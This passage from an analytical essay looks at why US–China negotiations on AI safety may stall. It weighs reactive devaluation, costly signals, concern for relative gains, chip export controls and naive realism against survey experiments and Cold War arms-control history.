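| Sunk: X has paid and can't recover it | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: X pays only if it fails to act | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment: X pays over time whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: X has paid and recovers it by acting | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four types, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility at each step. The four threats in the first column all carried no cost, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenario clearly affected the ratings a good deal. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

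Quek tested threats, which differ from promises to cooperate on AI. Reassuring a rival often requires exposing a weakness, so even sincere governments hesitate. Still, the results suggest that small goodwill gestures won't achieve much unless their costs are reducible. For instance, China or the United States could pay in advance for a staffed incident centre that is useful only if reports pass through it. Governments seem to prefer this sort of spending anyway. Quek and Dan Altman looked for states burning money simply to prove their resolve and found almost no clear-cut cases in the mainstream literature.

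People may also judge friendly and hostile gestures by different standards. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some asymmetry is reasonable, since a hostile government has more reason to fake friendliness than a friendly one has to fake hostility. But withdrawing much of an army weakens a country whatever its motives, and someone who gives that no weight is probably biased.

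Officials also show these differences in judgement, though they do respond to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's Knesset and found that both sunk costs and tied hands changed how they assessed another state's resolve. How credible the politicians found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. Two American senators given the same briefing could therefore disagree about whether a Chinese gesture meant anything, and the study does not show which of them would be right.

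### Relative advantage and chips

Even officials who understood each other's drafts perfectly could fail to agree, because each government may care how much the other gains. A deal that advanced American AI by one month and Chinese AI by six would benefit both countries but shrink the American lead. Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that both governments want humanity to survive, but that their interests conflict over relative gains and the distribution of power.

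In August 2018, during the US–China trade war, Quek and Eddy Yeung tested whether ordinary Americans think this way. Participants read that the United States proposed to remove import limits on China and that citizens of both countries would be better off. Some also read that the Chinese would gain significantly more. This addition lowered support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.29 points when the trading partner was an unnamed country.

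All these participants knew that Americans would gain, so they weren't inferring a hidden drawback from China's enthusiasm. They may have preferred not to see a rival grow stronger. This makes the test with guaranteed payoffs harder to interpret, because a discount that persists when people know the terms could reflect their preferences rather than a bias. The difference between the two drops is 0.42 points with a standard error of roughly 0.26, so the experiment is weak evidence that people care more about relative gains when the partner is China.

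The participants also did not want to hurt China for its own sake. Other groups read about new import limits that would help Americans and harm the Chinese. Support fell by 0.57 points when they learned that the Chinese would lose more than Americans gained. The University of Hong Kong describes this as concern for others offsetting concern for relative gains. If participants had wanted the largest possible lead, one would expect support to rise.

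Brutger and Rathbun (2020), in *Fair Play?*, found that Americans considered equal concessions and equal benefits the fairest outcome. They reacted especially badly when the United States ended up relatively worse off, but felt no such injustice when it came out ahead. This preference is harder to classify as either interest or bias. If people in China feel the same way about their own country, any visibly unequal deal will seem unfair to one public. Equality is hard to define for AI, since an identical cap on computing power would take more away from whichever country has more of it.

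Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) argue that worry about unequal gains helps explain US–China trade tensions, and that it should matter more in the declining power than in the rising one. If the same is true of AI, the American public would be harder to satisfy than the Chinese public. Brundage and Werner thought in April 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese systems had closed substantially in recent years, and a country that sees its lead shrinking has more reason to ask who benefits most from a deal.

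Export controls on advanced chips are probably the clearest conflict of interest in the talks. Washington restricts sales to stay ahead, and Beijing wants the restrictions lifted. Brundage and Werner judge that the controls have slowed China's progress overall, though they also pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of the chips they had. If they are right, a Chinese official who thinks the controls harm his country is correct, and a mediator couldn't change his mind.

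Such measures can affect opinion on other subjects too. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* reports survey experiments in China in which American protectionism reduced citizens' support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. If a study found that Chinese readers rated an AI proposal lower because it was American, part of that effect might be a reaction to what the United States has actually done.

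The most capable models raise a similar conflict. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). A model that helps a bank find holes in its own software can also help an attacker find them. An American who wants to keep the model out of Chinese hands could therefore understand the request correctly and still refuse it.

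### Promises that are hard to check

An agreement can suit both countries and still fail if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it. Brundage and Werner expect the two governments will need to make their commitments verifiable, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They suggest drawing inspiration from the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War exercise for checking nuclear treaties.

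Tracking computing power is much better for verifying some promises than others. Inspectors or instruments might detect a training run that exceeds an agreed limit, because it would use many chips for a long time. The incident channel, however, concerns what a model did and what its developer knew. An inspector who could measure the computing power of every data centre in China might still not know that a model had deceived its testers. Inspection also has a drawback, since inspectors learn things about data centres that a rival would like to know.

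A government has little reason to report an embarrassing failure if no one else can detect it. Suppose it gains 4 points by hiding an incident and loses 10 if the incident is discovered. Hiding is then worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below 40%. This is true whoever drafted the agreement, so an anonymous text would not help. Quek has also studied the political losses that leaders suffer when they promise not to fight and then do. A similar penalty might hold a government to a public promise on AI, but only if the public would hear about a breach.

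Verification would also reduce some source effects. If the United States could check Chinese reports, it would judge Chinese honesty mostly by the checks, and who wrote the agreement would matter less. Sceptics of reactive devaluation can therefore argue that better inspection would help an agreement more than efforts to correct negotiators' biases.

### "Chips for safety" and safety in parallel

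Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues against any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its chip controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Such a trade is an obvious remedy if interests are the obstacle. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. On his account, these conflicting aims explain why the meeting failed, even if neither side undervalued the other's offers.

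Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives a reason to keep the subjects apart. The safety of advanced AI is a complex, changing problem, and he thinks a government that works on it as a half-hearted concession to another country will not make progress. This seems right about research but is less convincing about narrow tasks that the other side can observe, such as answering a hotline or running an agreed test. A government can do those adequately even if it agreed to them only in return for something else. Trading across subjects is also a normal way to reach a deal when each side cares more about a different one.

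A stronger objection is that the two halves of the trade are not equally reversible. The United States can't easily take back chips once Chinese companies have installed them, but China could let its safety measures lapse. Combining chips and incident warnings in one package would also expose the warnings to doubts that are justified only for chips. If warnings resemble the first row of the earlier table and chip deals the second, an American should give a Chinese proposal on warnings a 62.5% chance of being good for her country and one on chips an 18% chance.

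Under Sheehan's alternative, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own models because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would also exchange information about emerging threats and how to test for dangerous capabilities. He thinks enforceable, binding agreements are probably impossible for now and treats them as a bonus. Some exchanges would help the rival a little, which he accepts if the gain in safety is large enough by comparison. For example, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

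Sheehan thinks that trust between the two powers is unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials couldn't take Chinese officials at their word that they were testing for some risk, but a detailed conversation would often reveal whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about it. Such evidence resembles a reducible cost, because a government that has built good tests has spent money it can recover only by using them. The evidence is weaker than verification, however, because engineers can understand a risk well and still work for a government that decides to ignore it.

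MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, also want a modest exchange of technical practices without trading concessions. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Their example of a shared understanding is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. They argue that the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but that each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and didn't make this depend on the other doing the same.

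MacCarthy and Schonander cite two people who hope for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander considered this too ambitious for the next phase, though they allowed for a commitment to make contact about urgent developments. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September is closer to that smaller commitment, because it doesn't limit anyone's models.

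This is roughly what one would expect if interests decide the outcome. The governments agreed on something that let both keep their positions, and avoided subjects on which they would have had to give something up. The parallel approach is limited in the same way, because it covers safety measures that each government would take by itself but not those that a government would take only if its rival did too. A long delay before releasing a powerful model is an example of the second kind, because a country that waits alone may lose its lead. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

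### How interests and biases can act together

All of this is compatible with reactive devaluation. In *Why Negotiations Fail*, Mnookin (1993) treats it as one of four barriers to agreement, alongside strategic behaviour, errors of judgement and the principal–agent problem, in which a negotiator's interests differ from those of the people she represents. Voters' bias can also give a negotiator an interest in refusing an offer. An American official might privately think a Chinese draft is fair but still reject it because accepting it would damage her career.

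The invented incident scheme from the first section, worth +10 with honest reporting and −5 without it, can show when a bias would change a decision. With a chance *p* of honest reporting, the scheme is worth

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5,

which is positive when *p* is above about 33%. Suppose that reactive devaluation takes 2 points off the rating of any Chinese draft. The official now accepts only if 15*p* − 5 is greater than 2, which requires *p* to be above about 47%.

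The bias therefore prevents an agreement worthwhile for the United States when the chance of honest reporting is between 33% and 47%. Above that range, the official undervalues the draft but still accepts it. Below it, she would be right to refuse, and would do so even without the bias. Better verification could bring about an agreement without changing the bias, for example by raising *p* from 40% to 60%. A mediator who removed the bias could also bring about an agreement at 40%, without any verification. A larger bias would widen the range.

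Bias can also change *p* itself. An American government that wrongly expects Chinese silence may hold back its own warnings. Chinese officials would then have good reason to hold back theirs. After a few years the record would support the original suspicion, so a discount that matches a rival's record could still have started as a bias.

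## The view that each side mistakes its own conduct for neutral

Officials who judge a rival by its record must first interpret the actions in it. An American official might see the export controls on chips as national defence, while her Chinese counterpart sees them as an attempt to hold his country back. Both could then reason carefully and still reach opposite conclusions about whom to trust. Naive realism is one explanation for why they interpret the same actions so differently.

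### The three tenets

Ross and Ward's 1996 chapter, *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*, describes naive realism in three tenets: I see the world objectively, other reasonable people will agree with me once they have the same information, and anyone who still disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased. An uninformed opponent needs a briefing and an irrational one needs patient argument, but there is little point in talking to a biased one. *Transcript*, You Are Not So Smart's interview with Ross, recounts his and Ward's conclusion that people enter political arguments confident that open-minded discussion will soon narrow the disagreement. That confidence usually doesn't last, and Ross was wary of dialogue groups for this reason, according to the Association for Psychological Science. AI talks could therefore leave the two delegations more suspicious than before if each came to explain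 itself and neither persuaded the other.

Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?* illustrates the idea with a comedian's joke that anyone who drives slower than you is an idiot and anyone who drives faster is a maniac. Each driver treats her own speed as the standard. An official can treat her own country's AI rules the same way and see looser rules abroad as reckless and tighter ones as backward.

Confidence in one's own objectivity isn't always a mistake, since one party to a dispute may have the facts right. Researchers therefore give both sides the same material and see whether their judgements move in opposite directions.

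### One broadcast and two complaints

In September 1982 a Lebanese militia allied with Israel massacred civilians in two Palestinian refugee camps in Beirut. Robert Vallone, Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same American television coverage of the massacre and reported the results in 1985. The students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour). Pro-Arab students gave it an average of 6.7 and pro-Israeli students 2.9. Each group thought the journalists favoured the other side, a pattern now known as the hostile media effect.

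Students without a strong allegiance gave an average rating of 3.8. The pro-Israeli students' average differed from that by 0.9 points and the pro-Arab students' by 2.9. The neutral students could also have been wrong, so these gaps don't prove that one group was fairer than the other. But the coverage couldn't favour both sides overall, so at least one group misjudged it.

The groups disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable. Pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Part of the dispute was therefore about the content of the programmes, so agreeing on a standard of fairness would not have ended it. A mediator who circulates a balanced summary of AI talks should expect complaints from both delegations. Those complaints wouldn't prove that the summary was balanced, because a bad summary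 can also draw complaints from both sides.

Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim pooled 34 studies of the hostile media effect in 2011 and found an average correlation of about 0.3, which is moderate by the standards of social psychology. The effect is thus better established than reactive devaluation.

### Overestimated differences

People can also misjudge how far apart the two sides are. Robinson and colleagues asked people on opposite sides of a dispute to interpret the facts and to predict how others would interpret them. One dispute was about abortion, and another was about a 1986 attack in New York in which white youths chased a Black man onto a highway, where a car killed him. The two sides interpreted the facts differently, but the differences were smaller than they expected. Participants also tended to think that their own views were less influenced by ideology than their allies' views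 were.

If the same thing happens in the AI talks, American and Chinese officials might privately favour fairly similar definitions of a "serious incident" while each side expects the other to make extreme demands. Neither would then see much point in suggesting a compromise.

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a study that found this kind of error about China. The psychologist Shira Mor and her colleagues asked American and British students to estimate the values of Chinese students. The American and British students overestimated how strongly the Chinese students held collectivist values, which put the group before the individual. The actual values of the Western and Chinese students were quite similar. American adults made better estimates after thinking about what they had in common with a Chinese student.

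Abbe also describes a survey in which American adults said they preferred to reduce military activity in the South China Sea but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer China to escalate. Those who felt more similar to Chinese people tended to assume the Chinese shared their preferences. The survey is weaker evidence of error, because surveying only Americans can't show what Chinese citizens wanted.

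### Does believing in one's own objectivity do harm?

In a study published in 2020, Michael Schwalbe, Geoffrey Cohen and Ross questioned supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton at three points around the televised debates of the 2016 American presidential election. Both groups thought that appropriate considerations influenced their own side more than the other, and that bias influenced the other side more. The difference was about the same size in both groups.

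Supporters who showed this pattern more strongly gave more one-sided judgements of who had won the debates later on. Their political attitudes also became more polarised, and they felt more antipathy towards their opponents. These links remained after the researchers accounted for people's initial partisanship. In a second study, two days before the election, the researchers found similar differences in how people rated political bloggers. Participants whose ratings differed more were more willing to describe the other candidate's supporters as evil.

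The evidence is correlational. People who already disliked their opponents might both call them biased and become more hostile over time, without the first causing the second. Measuring partisanship at the outset can't rule this out completely. Ross also co-wrote all three of these founding studies, though other teams have contributed to the evidence on the hostile media effect.

### Mirror images

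The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner noticed something similar between countries when he visited the Soviet Union and talked with ordinary people in Russian. In a 1961 article, he reported that the Russians' distorted picture of the United States was "curiously similar to our view of them", and he called this a mirror image. People on each side thought the other government was the aggressor, deceived and exploited its own people, and could not be trusted.

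Bronfenbrenner warned that such images could become self-fulfilling. But his report rests on conversations he had as a traveller in a country where speaking freely to an American was risky. Two opposed images can also be similar without being equally false. If both governments really are trying to gain an advantage, both hostile images may be partly accurate.

Abbe sees mirror images between the United States and China today, with each calling the other expansionist and exploitative. She illustrates the problem with "four ways of seeing," an exercise the US Army once taught. Students write down how each side sees itself and how each sees the other. When the two sides hold mirror images, each describes itself in the same flattering terms and its rival in the same hostile ones.

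The Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysed surveys of elites and the public in both countries and found large gaps in how Americans and Chinese saw each side's basic traits. But individuals who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other. This is mildly encouraging for diplomacy, because negotiators might be able to reduce hostility towards a rival without asking people to be less proud of their own country.

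### Parallel surveys in China and the United States

Most of the older experiments concern disputes among Americans. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran a more direct test in parallel surveys of the Chinese and American publics. They collected the data in 2016 and published the results in 2024.

Respondents considered two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. Abbe reports that people in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. This thinking underlies a security dilemma, and naive realism would predict it. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more negatively than Americans judged Chinese intentions. Kertzer, in *Research*, a page summarizing his publications, also describes the pattern as especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

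That asymmetry doesn't prove that the Chinese respondents were more biased. In 2016, American forces operated near China far more than Chinese forces operated near the United States, and an impartial observer might have taken this into account. The more telling result is that each public judged its own side much more favorably.

To test perspective-taking, the researchers also asked some respondents to consider how the other side saw the situation before choosing a response. This made Americans more inclined to answer a Chinese de-escalation with an American one, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after the United States had de-escalated.

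Abbe gives two accounts of this reaction. In one, Chinese respondents took de-escalation as a sign of weakness. In the other, perspective-taking strengthened their existing tendency to see American actions as signs of resolve. The accounts are hard to reconcile, since a weak opponent and a resolute one call for different responses, but neither suggests that respondents saw much goodwill in American actions. The University of Hong Kong summary describes the general condition as a perceived threat to people's identities and goals.

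The preprint *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It used replication data from surveys and experiments in the two countries and reported that perspective-taking reduced the preference for escalation. But an average could hide opposite national effects. For example, if the exercise lowered support for escalation by 8 points among Americans and raised it by 4 points among Chinese respondents, a sample with equal numbers from each country would show a fall of 2 points. The preprint also found that nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, more strongly when people attributed hostile motives to the other side.

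American opinion has also changed since 2016. Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who saw China as an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. The share with a favourable view of China rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, but 71% still had an unfavourable one. Abbe suggests that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese respondents did. Testing this would require repeating the experiment.

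### Why imagining the rival's view can fail

Perspective-taking may fail even when people try sincerely, because they imagine the wrong thing. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested this with 839 people in the United States. Some rated the dangers that climate change or illegal immigration posed to them across nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. Others guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people gave or might plausibly have given.

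Participants who themselves thought the issue dangerous did better than random guessing. Those who didn't were no more likely than chance to give an accurate answer, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones. They seem to have made an effort but had the wrong picture of a worried person. Thinking first about that person's emotions did not significantly help. A shared belief about the danger explained the results better than shared political allegiance did.

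An American official who thinks Beijing has nothing to fear from the chip controls is in a similar position. If she is asked to see the controls as Beijing does, she may imagine a Chinese official calculating how to exploit American openness, when the real one is worried about his country's access to computing power. The exercise would then confirm her suspicions. The comparison isn't exact, because Landau-Wells's participants had no adversary and were judging other Americans.

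The effect of perspective-taking can also depend on a person's politics. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about ratifying an invented agreement on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some first considered the viewpoint of the Chinese or Indian leader. The results were mixed, and Landau-Wells notes that the exercise increased cooperation only among people with certain partisan leanings. This study resembles the AI talks more than the military scenarios do, because it concerned a treaty.

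### Four reassurances that did little

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other ideas for calming a security dilemma. They ran parallel survey experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Some respondents received prompts about one of four considerations that scholars expect to reduce fear of a rival:

- Offensive and defensive weapons may be distinguishable, so a purely defensive build-up need not alarm anyone.
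- The two economies depend on each other, which makes a conflict expensive.
- Nuclear weapons protect both countries from conquest.
- The rival feels threatened too, so its hostile behaviour may be a reaction to one's own.

None of these prompts appeared to reduce threat perceptions easily. The last one's failure is particularly relevant to naive realism because that prompt addressed the assumption that only the other side's conduct needs explaining. People who already regard their own country as obviously peaceful may take the rival's fear as a pretence or as another sign of irrationality.

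However, a survey prompt about trade is a weak substitute for trade itself. Respondents may already know that trade makes war costly and have taken this into account. Decades of trade could have made both publics less hostile than they would otherwise have been, even if a reminder has no further effect. The second wave was also a hard test because only 14% of Americans viewed China favourably that year.

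Two of the considerations would be less reassuring in AI than in conventional defence. A rival can't easily tell whether a model that finds software vulnerabilities is meant for defence or attack. The two economies also depend on each other for chips and chip materials, but each government has treated this dependence as a weakness to reduce.

### Whether American findings carry over

Vallone and colleagues, Robinson and colleagues, and Schwalbe and colleagues all studied Americans. Abbe's review gives some reasons to expect Chinese observers to think differently. Western observers tend to explain behaviour by a person's character, whereas East Asian observers pay more attention to circumstances. In one experiment, participants predicted whether someone who had helped before would help again if it meant missing another commitment. Korean participants considered both the person's past behaviour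 and the new situation, while Americans tended to disregard the situation.

If Chinese officials think like those Koreans, they should be more likely to attribute an American demand to Congress or an approaching election. They might then be less likely to blame a disagreement on bias. An American official who focuses on character would be more likely to conclude that her counterpart is a true believer or a cheat.

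Other experiments measured how well people keep track of what a partner can see. Participants moved objects around a grid on instructions from someone who couldn't see all the objects. Abbe reports that 65% of the American participants moved a wrong object or had to ask what their partner meant, while only one Chinese participant did. But British and Taiwanese adults made similar errors on a similar task. Another team compared Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks and found very few differences. Abbe warns that journals may favour studies that find cultural differences, and that the Chinese participants in this research tend to be better educated than the Chinese population as a whole.

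Even a real Chinese advantage at seeing another person's view might not help diplomacy. In the 2016 surveys, it was the Chinese respondents who became more inclined to escalate after considering the American view. In a related experiment that Abbe describes, students in Zhejiang province decided how much money to send to a partner. Perspective-taking led them to send more in cooperative situations and less in competitive ones. Understanding what a partner wants makes it easier to help them, but it also gives people more to worry about when they are competing.

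Americans and Chinese may have different ideas about neutrality. Abbe reports a study of people with a high need for closure, meaning a strong desire for a quick, clear answer. The Americans among them wanted a neutral third party to intervene in a conflict, while the Chinese participants wanted someone familiar to those involved. If Chinese officials share that preference, an outsider with no ties to either government could seem fair to Americans but uninformed to those officials.

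Findings from surveys of ordinary people may also apply to officials. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two. Making decisions in groups does not seem to reduce bias. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as susceptible as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation. This is also useful evidence for reactive devaluation because Ross was not on the team. In another experiment, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when they received new information.

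These results cast doubt on the assumption that a delegation's expertise will protect it. This conclusion is less certain for Chinese delegations, because researchers have much better access to American and European politicians than to serving Chinese officials.

### How the two governments describe themselves

The two governments often seem to describe the same conduct in opposite terms. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, defended the American chip controls as "tailored measures" and denied that they were a "technology blockade", a term he attributed to Beijing. A month earlier, Xi had accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression".

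The roles reversed in October 2025, when China announced new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and many other products. The rules included case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing presented them as a legitimate way to protect national security, much as Washington had presented its own controls. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them "a global supply-chain power grab".

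The two sets of controls differed in scope and purpose, so using different words for them isn't necessarily a double standard. But each government had rejected the other's national-security argument and then made a similar one itself. Less than two weeks before the Chinese announcement, the United States had extended its restrictions to many subsidiaries of companies it had already blacklisted. Trump nonetheless described China's move as "a real surprise". An official who considers her own restrictions routine would have little reason to expect retaliation.

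The governments also disagree about what makes an AI model neutral. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that federal agencies buy language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommended testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese regulator may see this as ordinary content safety, just as an American regulator sees the objectivity requirement. If the two governments tried to agree on a shared safety test for models, this difference could emerge as soon as they chose the questions.

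The same plan also calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and American officials have since said that talks with China work because the United States is ahead. This could be true, since a rival that is far behind might be keener to discuss limits. But in Beijing it can sound as if China must accept a permanent disadvantage before anyone will discuss safety with it.

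Chinese officials call China's conduct constructive and responsible. The country's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. The principle is worded to apply to every country, but it also serves Chinese interests, because its obvious targets are American alliances and export controls. An American reader may notice only the self-interest, while a Chinese reader may find the principle so plainly fair that American objections seem to confirm the need for it.

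### The distillation dispute

In September 2026, the same month Bessent proposed the incident alerts, the United States accused Chinese developers of distilling American AI models. China rejected the accusation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to obtain much of its ability at a lower cost. Developers routinely distill their own models, but American companies commonly forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

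Part of this dispute is factual. An American company might find thousands of accounts sending its model unusual, systematic questions and trace them to a Chinese developer. If so, Beijing's denial would be false, whether or not the official who issued it knew. Naive realism wouldn't explain much of that part of the dispute, and a mediator would do better to look for evidence that both sides could examine.

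The rest of the disagreement is about what to call the practice. An American executive may consider large-scale distillation theft, because it copies abilities that her company spent a lot of money to develop. A Chinese engineer may see it as learning from a product that anyone can pay to use. He might add that American companies trained their own models on books and websites without asking most of the authors. Each could sincerely hold their own position and regard the other's as an excuse.

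The dispute also affects the incident channel. Washington could see a large distillation campaign against an American company as a serious incident, while Beijing could see it as normal competition. If the two governments don't settle whether distillation counts as an incident, Chinese officials might take the first American alert about it as an accusation presented as a safety warning.

### What official statements cannot show

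Statements like these are poor evidence of what officials believe. An American official might privately accept that the chip controls are partly meant to hold China back and still call them narrow, because allies find that easier to support. A Chinese spokesperson may think a particular American complaint is reasonable and reject it because his job requires it. Both would say the same things in public as a sincere naive realist. Quoting the harshest phrases from each side also exaggerates the symmetry between them, since officials say many milder things that are quoted less often.

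Officials' predictions of how a rival will react are a better test of whether they sincerely think a policy is harmless than their descriptions of it. Officials who know a policy will hurt the rival should expect a reaction and prepare for it, while those who sincerely think it harmless should be caught unprepared. Private memos or records of preparations would be more informative than a press conference. Trump's professed surprise at China's rare-earth controls is ambiguous, because a president can gain from portraying a rival's move as unprovoked.

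Private contacts sometimes give a clearer view. Abbe recounts that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Chinese general Li Zuocheng in 2020 because the Chinese government feared an imminent American attack. Milley later testified that he had called to correct the misunderstanding. The episode suggests that serious misreadings occur at the top of government. It also shows that American officials with good information about Chinese fears can recognise how their country looks from Beijing, so naive realism can be corrected.

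Public descriptions can affect an agreement even when nobody believes them. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways a Chinese leader might justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above the baseline for making concessions when the leader cited China's peaceful identity or accepted UN mediation, and fell when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats. In a later experiment during the trade war, Quek and John Koo found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting the outcome as a win. American claims of a win could undermine that effort, even if the United States was the one backing down.

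The first result may not apply fully to AI, because a technological lead is not a military threat. Still, if an American official tells voters that China came to the talks because it was behind, Chinese leaders may find it harder to defend any concession at home.

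## Whether the effect appears in real negotiations

Governments eventually release minutes and memos from negotiations. Historians now have many such records from the arms talks of the 1980s, which involved the same two rivals as the Reagan–Gorbachev survey. They sometimes show how officials privately reacted to a rival's offer.

Officials might react less strongly than pedestrians did, because they spend months on a text. Kertzer and his colleagues reran several survey experiments with different amounts of background information and found that more detail weakened the effects. In other work, he, Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy found that people favour standing firm and retaliating when they judge intuitively, but tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully. If both findings carry over, an author's name should matter less after negotiators have read a draft many times. But negotiators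 also follow instructions, and even if they come to like a draft, they may still need approval from people at home who have read only a summary.

### Officials compared with the public

Kertzer's comparison of 162 paired treatments is the main evidence that political elites respond to experiments much as other people do. After correcting for the number of tests, he found a significant difference between the two groups' responses in only 19 cases, or 12%. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that this result survives reasonable changes in which treatments to include, but also that most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group. If a treatment doesn't change people's answers, elites and the public will look alike even if they are very different.

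Only 28 treatments had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. The two groups reacted differently to 43% of the 28 and 63% of the 30. These percentages probably exaggerate the gap between the groups, because selecting treatments with large effects in one group also selects those in which chance inflated that group's result.

Officials may resemble the public more in the biases that psychologists had already established than in their other reactions. Guntermann and Lenz's counts imply that elites and the public differed in 5 of 24 treatments involving such biases, compared with 27 of 66 others, before any correction for the number of tests. However, 24 is a small number of treatments.

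Officials can also misjudge their own public. Kertzer and several co-authors compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 other Americans. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official who turns down a good agreement for fear of a public backlash may therefore be wrong to expect one.

### Deciding in groups

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments that groups were as prone to reactive devaluation as individuals. Neither a hierarchy nor a more equal group structure reduced the biases tested by much. Groups with more varied members were about as biased as the rest and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

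In the experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues, groups rated an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm, higher than individuals did and then revised their ratings less. Together, these tendencies can widen the gap between groups and individuals. In a hypothetical case, an individual initially thinks a rival is 60% likely to stand firm, and a group thinks 70%. The rival then makes a gesture that suggests 30%. If the individual moves halfway to that figure and the group moves a quarter of the way, they end at 45% and 60%, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 15.

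However, resolve is different from ill will, and a group that thinks a rival is determined might offer it better terms to avoid a fight. The experiment is therefore evidence that groups learn slowly, but not that they devalue a rival's offers. Slow learning would still have mattered in 1985, when American officials had to decide whether Gorbachev differed from his predecessors.

The choice of advisers seems to matter too. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues examined 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own outlook. Presidents pick their advisers, so this doesn't prove that the advice caused the choices.

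### The zero option

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of American cruise and Pershing missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union gave up its own intermediate-range missiles, which were already in place. Moscow refused this "zero option". In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which was based on the same principle.

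The idea passed from one group to another more than once. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in Boston Review that an American official told a European peace campaigner, with a chuckle, that the administration had got it from the protesters' banners. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official hostile to arms control, made it American policy. Six years later, Gorbachev removed the last big obstacle by dropping his demand that any deal on these missiles also restrict Reagan's planned missile defences.

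Some of the plan's American backers had not wanted Moscow to agree. Thomas Graham, then a senior arms control official, said the administration chose the zero option to make sure the talks failed and the deployment went ahead. Other officials denied this, but Perle recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger resisted the plan at first because he "was afraid the Soviets would accept it".

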